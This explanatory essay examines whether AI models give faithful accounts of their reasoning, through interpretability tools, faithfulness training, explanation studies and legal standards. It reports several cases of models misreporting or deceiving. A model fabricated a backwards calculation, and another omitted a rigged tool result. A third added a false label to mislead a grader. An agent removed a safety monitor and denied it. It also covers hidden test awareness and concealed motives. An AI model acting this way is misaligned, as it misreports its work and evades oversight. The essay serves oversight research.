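The same paper describes a more worrying example. The researchers gave the model a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't compute internally, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out a calculation that arrived at 4, but the attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it. Someone reading the calculation would have seen no sign of this. A hint test would have shown that the user's answer mattered, but the graph also showed how the model used it.

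The researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed hours to understand the graph. A screening service that reads hundreds of mammograms a week couldn't check its model's accounts this way.

### Turning activations into text

A faster approach is to have a model translate activations into ordinary language. Engineers don't know what an activation means, so they can't check a translation directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead grade each translation on whether another model can reconstruct the original activation from it.

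The researchers run the model they want to study on some text and record h, its activation at one point. A copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, receives h and writes a few short paragraphs, z, describing it. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Training then adjusts both copies to reduce the rebuilding error:

error = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt, and the double bars with the square mean that the researchers take the difference between each pair of numbers, square it and add up the results. They report success as the share of variance explained:

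variance explained = 1 − error / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor reduces the error to 3, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the text are true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which a paragraph about gardening could be used to rebuild an activation about tax law. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on readable summaries written by another model, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. They also tried rewording the texts, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well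 with the altered texts, so it was apparently using their ordinary meaning.

The researchers also checked whether the translations describe something the model uses. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the translations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a translation, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and pushed the model's real activation in that direction, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The experiment found evidence of an influence that the model left out and showed that the influence mattered, which is close to what the screening doctor would want to see. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and it didn't seem to appear at all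 in the publicly available version of the model.

### A tool that returned 492

While testing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that it sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one case, a user asked it to work out a sum using a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

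An outcome check would pass this answer, because 491 is correct. A log of the tool's output would show that the report left something out, but not why. According to the translations, the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then returned to its own figure. Words about deception and error appeared in the translations only when the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the conflict as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported this account of where 491 came from. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

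In another case, from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the translations suggested a worse motive. The instructions ruled out macros, small programs that automate steps. The model used one anyway and added a label saying it hadn't. The translations described the label as a way to mislead the grader, but none of this appeared in the model's written reasoning.

Anyone who read the code would have found the macro and seen that the label was false, without examining the model's internals. The translations helped with the question of motive, which can't be settled from outcomes or logs. OpenAI faced the same question when one of its agents removed a safety monitor and denied it. Motive matters in practice because it affects how well a fix works. If a model relies too much on its own arithmetic, a developer might fix it by training it to report conflicts, but that training could teach a model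 that is trying to fool its grader to hide the next macro better.

### Suspicions that models don't write down

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for test awareness that never appears in a model's chain of thought. They translated the activations at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as test-aware if any of its translations referred to a test.

Anthropic tested whether a model would take destructive actions while coding. It reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of responses, though the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

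Nobody can check these figures directly, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Instead, the researchers made changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and checked whether the measure moved in the same direction. When they rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, although some of the falls were small enough to be chance. The measure also rose or fell as expected when they altered activations associated with being tested.

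So the method seems to detect something real, but the percentages aren't meaningful, because checking 100 points in each response instead of 50 would have raised them. The method also failed in a case where the answer was known. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the translations showed the model suspecting a test less often than it said so in writing. Fifty points were too few to hit the relevant sentences in a long response, and even translations taken right beside those sentences showed no awareness of being tested.

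A translation alone also can't show whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. To find out, an overseer would need to remove the suspicion and see whether the model behaves differently.

### When the translation is wrong

The translations also contain confabulations. One described a phrase about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text the model was reading. Another, for a passage about Korean royal history, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. False claims were usually related to the text's subject, and broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the translations of neighbouring words were also more reliable. Longer training improved the rebuilding score but hardly changed the rate of false claims.

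When a verbaliser translates a model's activations into text, researchers can catch an invented quotation by reading the original text, but they have no equivalent way to check a description of the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is itself a language model, started from a copy of the one under investigation, and it could infer a sensible-sounding motive that the activation doesn't contain. An overseer who uses it to check a process account is therefore comparing one plausible text with another.

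There are still reasons to prefer the translation to the model's own account. Training rewards the verbaliser for rebuilding activations, not for making the model look good. The verbaliser also receives a single activation without the conversation, so it has less material for inventing an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the translations as a source of hypotheses and test the important ones with other methods, as they did with the 491 case.

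That approach once helped researchers trace a model's error to a cause that anyone could inspect. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations suggested that the model had inferred from very little evidence that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

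### What models can report about themselves

Demanding a faithful account makes sense only if the model has some access to what happens inside it. In 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested for such access by recording the activations that go with a concept, adding them to the model during an unrelated conversation, and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when none had been added.

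In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally it called the word an accident. If he had also added the matching activations to an earlier part of the conversation, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a reason. The people who defended photographs they hadn't chosen did something similar, but Lindsey knew exactly which activations he had changed. The model's answer depended on its earlier activations, which is a limited kind of self-knowledge, but he could fool it by altering them.

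Anthropic's researchers later tried to work out which parts of a model's activity it can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model produces, then and later, averaged over 1,000 different prompts. The result is a list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say:

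word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the activation and J is a table of averaged effects on the model's last layer. The norm step rescales the result, W converts it into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", but also "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and when the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it hadn't before. This shows that the model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior, which the work on test awareness had not shown.

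The researchers conclude that a model can report and reason with a small part of its activity, while a much larger part runs automatically. If they are right, a model cannot meet some demands for faithful accounts. It might be unable to report how it detected a faint pattern in a mammogram, much as the breast specialists couldn't say where the abnormality was. An overseer could fairly blame the model for leaving out a suspicion it was already able to express, but she would need to inspect its internal workings to learn about the automatic part.

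The lens covers only concepts that fit a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards some of the noise. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. His replication appears in the commentaries that Anthropic published from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

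### Goodfire's claims about neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that models are much easier to read than most of the field had thought. Researchers had tried for years to interpret single neurons, the small units that make up a network, and had mostly failed. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many people, including Cammarata, took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together to save space. Cammarata now says the neuron detects V shapes.

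A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each direction a pole. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Goodfire estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, leaving 2–4% unexplained. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates the share with one main meaning at about 70%, based on a sample of 500.

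Some of the rise comes from better tools and some from a different way of counting. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work solid but says that 1.7% and 90% don't measure the same thing. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Nanda's view that the essay is "not a significant update" to the overall picture and that it defines a single meaning too loosely. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on what someone counts as one thing, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

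Later work gives the hypothesis some support. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, though mostly neurons for related concepts. Goodfire's own technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as units that researchers can describe briefly and whose activity they can predict.

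Knowing what each neuron represents is not enough to check an AI's account of its answer, because the explanation lies in how the neurons combine. As the Hindustan Times reports it, Nanda worries that a harmless neuron for pointed objects could form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. The number of neurons involved is also large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep active to predict text almost as well as it does with all of them. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron had a clear meaning, an engineer would have to piece together more of them for each word in a larger model.

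Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an earlier disappointment in the field. In 2023, researchers had high hopes of mapping concepts to combinations of neurons. Within two years, different teams were producing different maps of the same model, and tools built on the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection. Goodfire's results may hold up better, but nobody has yet used them to verify a leading model's account of an important decision.

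### How much an overseer can verify now

The companies with the best access don't rely on these tools alone. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand models completely to safety work that should bring benefits within 18 months. Smith and colleagues announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Without writing out its reasoning, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models could. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but the team says they aren't reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that many monitoring techniques are new and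 that researchers understand their limits poorly.

An experiment with a known answer gives some idea of how unreliable these translations are. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed its graders would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this motive. An AI auditor then investigated the model. It identified the hidden motive in 12–15% of its investigations with the translations and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The layer also mattered, since translations from a later layer of the model mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them.

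Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that her model has a hidden motive. If an investigation finds such a motive 15% of the time when one exists and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 4.3%. If she ran 20 investigations on a model like Anthropic's, at least one would find the motive about 96% of the time, but only about three of the 20 reports would be correct, and she would have to work out which. A different model might hide its motive somewhere the translations don't cover.

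For now, internal evidence is much better at exposing a false account than at confirming a true one. If the screening model's account is that it ignored the referral letter, but the doctor's suspicion of cancer appears repeatedly in translations of its activations just before it recommends a biopsy, the hospital has good reason to investigate. The letter's absence from the translations wouldn't confirm the account, because the translations may have missed it.

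The verbaliser writes about 500 words or parts of words for each activation it reads, so translating a whole 200-word report would produce about 100,000. A developer could do that for a disputed case or a small sample, but not for every mammogram. To find out whether the letter changes recommendations, the hospital would do better to rerun a thousand old cases with the letters removed, which it can do without the developer's help. It needs the developer when the reruns show a problem that the letter doesn't explain, or when it doesn't know what to remove.

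## What a stricter demand costs, and how it can backfire

If a hospital refused to use any model that can't give a faithful account of how it reached its answers, its patients might miss out on a more accurate model. Developers might also respond by making their models' accounts more convincing without making them more faithful.

### Giving up a more accurate model

Suppose 100 of the people a service screens each year have cancer, and the service can choose between two models that recommend the same number of unnecessary biopsies. The explainable model misses 15 of the cancers and the opaque one misses 10. Under a rule that allows only the explainable model, the service would miss five more cancers a year than it would with the opaque one.

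The rule could still be worth having if the opaque model might have a hidden fault. Say that a fault such as depending on referral letters would raise its misses to 30, and that a faithful account would have exposed the fault before anyone used the model. If q is the probability of the fault, the expected number of cancers the opaque model misses in a year is

10 × (1 − q) + 30 × q = 10 + 20q

This equals 15 when q is 25%, so the hospital should choose the opaque model if it thinks the fault is less likely than that.

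Other checks raise this threshold. If radiologists reread a sample of the cleared images and discover the fault after six months, the fault causes 10 extra misses instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 50%. The threshold is also 50% if the explainable model is just as likely to have the fault and its account would reveal it only half the time. If both are true, the opaque model is at least as good however likely the fault is. If neither is true and the explainable model misses only 11 cancers, the threshold falls to 5%.

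There may be no gap in accuracy. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) point out that a fairly simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, and suggest that developers could show users the results of both.

### What the public would choose

Many people say they want explanations but would give them up for accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In one, people on average rated explanations as more than moderately important at every level of model accuracy from 60% to 90%. In others, they moved a slider between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable AI that was not at all accurate, and on average they leaned towards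 accuracy. They leaned slightly further when the stakes were high, although high stakes also made them care more about explanations.

The slider made accuracy an easy choice, since few people would want a useless answer even if it were perfectly explained. The researchers also acknowledge that mentioning mistakes in their definition of accuracy may have made accuracy more attractive.

Two citizens' juries considered more realistic options. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days hearing from experts and discussing when AI should explain itself. They chose between three imaginary systems for each of four decisions, and van der Veer and colleagues report their votes:

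| Decision | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a stroke patient needed a fast, correct diagnosis and could hear the reasons later. But a rejected job applicant could use the reasons to challenge the decision or do better next time.

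The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), helped commission the juries. According to its *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), only one juror thought AI should explain its decisions where a person normally wouldn't. Most thought that where people do give explanations, AI should give similar ones. When the ICO consulted people from industry, some saw no reason to expect more detail from AI than from people, while others wanted a higher standard for AI because people tend to give explanations that make themselves look good.

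The jurors' answers support holding AI and human experts to the same standard when explaining decisions to patients, but they are weaker evidence about what an overseer should demand, because the juries considered explanations for the person affected. One juror did say that the explanation for a kidney match would matter only if something went wrong and led to an inquiry, which is when an overseer would want it. Doctors may also want more explanation than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though nobody asked them to give up accuracy for it.

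### Paying for readable reasoning

Readable reasoning uses computing power. If a language model writes a third more, its answer costs about a third more to produce. A developer could replace a large model that writes little with a smaller one that has to write out its steps, but the smaller one might need far more words to solve the same problem.

Extra words don't always make a model's reasoning more informative, and reasoning can become more faithful without getting longer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) made OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b reason for longer, but this didn't help a monitor reading the reasoning to detect the influence of planted hints. They then tried two ways of training the model to reason more faithfully. Rewarding the best of several attempts increased the average length of its reasoning from 137 words to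 187. Having the model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning, then training it on the new versions, left the average almost unchanged at 133 words and was about five times as efficient.

Verifying an account can take much more computation than producing it. If a patient's file contains 20 items, deleting each one in turn takes 20 extra runs of the model. Testing every pair, in case two items carry the same information, takes another 190. A hospital could afford this for a sample of patients but probably not for all of them. Some people the ICO consulted thought organisations called explainable AI technically impossible when the real obstacle was cost.

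### Rewarding accounts that look good

If hospitals demand good accounts, developers will train their models to produce them, and someone will have to grade the accounts. Suppose the graders give high scores to accounts that cite something in the image, such as the irregular edge, and low scores to those that attribute the decision to the referral letter. Training then makes the first kind of account more common, while the model still depends on the letter. This leaves the doctor who runs the screening service worse off, because before the training an occasional mention of the letter gave her something to investigate.

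Penalising unwanted content in a chain of thought can likewise remove the content without removing the conduct.

To avoid this, graders need evidence of what produced the answer in addition to the account. A hospital can create the same pressure without training anything. If it stops using a model whose account discloses a bad reason but keeps one whose account discloses none, developers will sell more models of the second kind. Radiologists would also learn to keep quiet about the letters if people were fired for admitting to them.

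### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. Some worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

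The radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did best. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists working alone, and 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists given the plain diagnosis. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), so the explanation may not account for the whole improvement. The advantage remained after adjusting for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used only the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong.

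The list of five did more harm. When GPT-4's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% in the other two groups. Radiologists followed the advice about as often whether or not the explanation was correct. This is a bad sign for any plan that relies on experts to spot a false account by reading it.

Several other experiments found that explanations make people follow AI more without making them better at noticing its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance. People were rejecting too much good advice, so if both changes are real, explanations improve decisions overall whenever the AI is right more than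 about a third of the time, though not for the people who receive wrong advice.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people who saw only the AI's predictions relied more on accurate predictions than on wrong ones. Explanations weakened this ability, raising reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study of skin disease in which explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's confidence even when the model was wrong.

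Explanations seem to help more when readers can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, where a reader can check an argument against the question's text. With the model's explanations, people avoided 47.5% of its errors, up from 27.5% when they saw only its answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Fok and Weld saw the same pattern in earlier tests.

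These experiments didn't compare faithful accounts with unfaithful ones, so they don't show that faithful accounts mislead people more. But a faithful account could still mislead people by citing an irregular edge that the model did rely on but that was really a shadow. One precaution is to give process accounts to the model's auditors but not to the radiologist deciding about a patient, who needs a justification she can check against the image.

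### Grading honesty separately

The simplest way to protect accounts from corruption is to collect them without training on them. If an account never affects the model's score, training doesn't directly push it to be more flattering. Some pressure remains if the developer uses the accounts to choose which version of the model to sell. Picking the version with the most reassuring accounts out of ten still favors reassuring accounts, though more weakly than training on them would.

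Developers can also reward honesty separately from the task. OpenAI researchers explored this in 2025 under the name "confessions". The model gives its answer and then reports on how it behaved, and the grader scores the report only for honesty. Admitting a shortcut doesn't lower the score for the answer, so the model loses its main incentive to hide it. The grader still has to recognise a false report.

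In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call another risk strategic delusion. They define an honest AI as one that says only what it believes. If training rewards a false statement and also requires honesty, the AI can satisfy both by coming to believe the statement. A screening model might then sincerely report that it ignores referral letters, even though deleting them would change its recommendations. A check that compared its statements with its beliefs would not catch the error.

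### Training accounts to predict behaviour

Hase and Potts avoid the question of belief by rewarding reasoning that helps someone predict what the model will do. In their version of the hint test, a second model read the first model's reasoning about a question with a hint and predicted what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to try to make the prediction correct. Training then made reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

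They scored the results with

score = √(share of hint-influenced answers caught × share of other answers correctly cleared)

Training raised the monitor's score by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions, on a scale where flagging every answer, or none, scores zero. On one set, the monitor caught 12% of the influenced answers before training. Afterwards it caught 87% and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the other answers.

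In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut when her husband had said he was saving it, and the user adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user without mentioning their opinion. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and gave the same answer as before. The training improved the model's account of its reasoning but did not change the flattery, as Hase and Potts intended. An overseer can then see the flattery and ask the developer to fix it.

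Instructions achieved much less than training. Hase and Potts tried asking a model for exhaustive reasoning, giving it Jacovi and Goldberg's description of faithfulness, and even explaining the test. The best of these prompts left it 25 points behind the trained version. A hospital therefore can't expect to get faithful accounts just by asking for them.

The gains carried over to kinds of hint that the model hadn't seen in training. A smaller model trained on general knowledge questions also improved on new question sets, including some from medical exams. But the method helped far less with ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance, where the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of four question sets, that improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning. Training on hints didn't help with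 ordinary changes, nor did training on ordinary changes help with hints. Training also usually lowered the model's accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two points, a loss the researchers think developers could easily recover.

Training also helped less with hints against an answer. It raised one model's score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. In the screening service, the model might learn to report that a letter mentioning cancer led it to recommend a biopsy, but still not report a letter that led it not to recommend one. Omitting the second letter is more dangerous, because without a biopsy there is no result to show that the recommendation was wrong.

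Faithfulness training could also go out of date when later training changes the model's behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this doesn't always happen. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to say how its answer would change without a particular cue, using correct explanations of its original behaviour. They minimised

total error = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

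where λ sets how strongly training discourages the model from changing its answers. The behaviour changed somewhat anyway. When the old explanations no longer fitted, the model described its new behaviour instead of repeating what it had learned in 63–82% of cases, depending on the task. With λ at zero, it described its old behaviour better than its new one.

The researchers then taught a model to answer nonsense questions without giving it explanations for the answers. It correctly predicted how removing a hint would change its answer 90.5% of the time on questions it had trained on, and 79.8% on new ones. Peters argued that people change their behaviour to match the reasons they give, whereas in this study the model's explanations changed to match its behaviour. If this holds more widely, developers wouldn't need to write new explanations after every update. But each model in the study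 learned a single task with one kind of cue, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether broader training would work as well.

Mayne and colleagues also want developers to train models on how well their explanations predict behaviour. That would make the prediction test less useful as an independent check, because a model might improve only on the kinds of change it had practised. An overseer should therefore test accounts with changes that the developer didn't use in training.

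### Asking for true statements instead

Evans and colleagues propose judging what an AI says by whether it is true, regardless of what the AI believes. To check the statement "this mass has an irregular edge", someone has to look at the mass. That is easier than deciding whether a model believes the statement or whether an explanation is good enough. Because nobody can be right all the time, they suggest a rule against *negligent falsehoods*, statements that current AI systems should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard could rise as systems improve.

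Evans and colleagues want a stricter standard of truthfulness for AI than for people. Laws against lying often require an intention to deceive, a test that is hard to apply to a machine, and a company can't hold an AI personally responsible as it can an employee. High standards may also be less of a burden for AI, since automated checks could cover far more of its statements and its freedom to lie probably matters less than a person's. Evans and colleagues worry that whoever decides what counts as true could use that power for censorship or propaganda. This danger is greater for political claims than for claims about the edge of a mass.

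The rule against false statements would cover some statements about the model's own conduct, such as the OpenAI coding agent's false denial that it had removed a safety monitor. "I recommended the biopsy because of the edge" is harder to judge, because checking its truth means checking whether the account is faithful. But the rule doesn't oblige the model to give an account. The model could point out the edge, say that masses with edges like that are often cancerous, and add that it doesn't know what decided its recommendation.

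That answer would be more honest than many accounts from people or machines, and accepting it wouldn't reward anyone for inventing a reason. But the doctor would learn nothing from it about the referral letter. She would have to find that fault by rereading images or rerunning old cases, and if the model always answered "I don't know," its answers would never help her decide where to look.

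## What law and professional rules already ask of people and machines

The law requires some decision-makers to explain their decisions and exempts others. A US bank that refuses someone a loan must tell the applicant why, whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision, while a jury that convicts someone of a crime never has to give its reasons. Laws can be wrong, so these rules don't settle what an overseer should demand from an AI. But lawmakers and judges usually had reasons for them, which may or may not apply to machines.

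When US law requires people to explain a decision, three conditions usually hold, according to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017). The decision affected someone else, knowing about an error would be useful (for instance because the victim could get compensation), and there is some reason to suspect an error. The suspicion can come from a strange input, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon, or from a strange result, as when a bank treats two similar applicants differently. Sometimes the decision-maker's position is enough. Company directors may have to explain decisions that look proper, because they could enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense.

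Explanations also take time. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly don't, since they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. Medicine therefore already holds newcomers to a stricter standard, which relaxes as they gain experience.

When the law does require an explanation, it typically wants to know whether a particular factor influenced the decision, and whether changing that factor would have changed the result. This is a process account rather than a justification. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that an AI system can supply one without anybody reading its internals. A separate program takes the same input x as the AI and predicts its decision by a rule people can understand. The explanation is faithful for that case if

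prediction of the simple rule = decision of the AI, for x and for small changes to x

Regulators can measure how often an AI's explanations are faithful, so they could require faithfulness in a set share of cases and let the AI use more complicated logic in the rest.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended that, for now, AI should have to explain its decisions wherever the law would require a person to. A weaker rule would let people avoid accountability by using machines, and a stricter one would make developers pay for explanations nobody needs, such as how a toaster determines that bread is done. They thought the standards for AI and people might diverge later. Their view that AI is immune to the social pressure that can distort human decisions is already out of date, because GPT-6 Astra's answers to health questions shifted towards the patient's own opinion.

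### Reasons for refusing a loan

US credit law comes close to holding people and machines to a single standard. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must be factors it scored, and if a person did, they must be factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. When a lender uses a score first and a loan officer second, the reasons come from whichever stage the applicant failed.

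The rule requires lenders to give faithful reasons, even when others would sound more plausible. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if nobody can see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender also cannot simply tick the closest reason on a standard form. In an example from the regulation's appendix, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender that counts only references from banks must report "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

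The same words are easier to enforce against a score than against a person. One approved method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed:

shortfall = average points of applicants who just passed − this applicant's points

Suppose people who just passed averaged 25 points for income and 20 for length of residence, while the applicant got 10 and 18. Her shortfalls are 15 and 2, so income is the reason to report. Nobody can do this calculation for a loan officer's judgment, so the officer has to report what she reviewed, and like the GPs in Plymouth she may have reviewed a fact that made no difference to her decision. The calculation is also less conclusive for a complex model, in which the effect of income may depend on everything else in the file. The bureau allows other methods if they give substantially similar results.

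Applicants don't learn much from these notices. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them, and the bureau thinks listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help them.

### Experts in court

Before an expert can testify to a jury in a US federal court, the judge must decide whether her method is good enough. The federal rule, reproduced in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, requires the side that calls her to show that her opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case.

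The rule doesn't require an expert to give a faithful account of how she formed her opinion. An engineer who blamed a valve at first glance and then confirmed it with calculations can present the calculations. An expert who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to her conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. The rule doesn't require anyone to test whether her explanation is true, though lawyers for the other side can question her about it.

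Rule 702 may not apply to AI output presented by a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer, because the technician isn't an expert. The federal committee that drafts evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. Judge Furman (2026), the committee's chair, sets out a revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Under this draft, anyone who offers AI output without an expert witness would have to meet Rule 702's reliability standards, and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

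That is stricter than the rule for people in one respect, since a human expert can explain her own method. The committee worries that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer could question a language model, but it might make up an explanation after the fact.

However, the draft doesn't require an explanation. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its method hasn't been shown to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and present studies that show a low error rate. The judge would also consider whether anyone had tested the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators had access to it, and whether its records allow others to reproduce the output. So good outcome checks can substitute for an explanation, much as the single-standard view recommends.

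Rule 707 may never take effect. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest possible start more than three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that at a meeting in October, the experts the committee had invited struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. By November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

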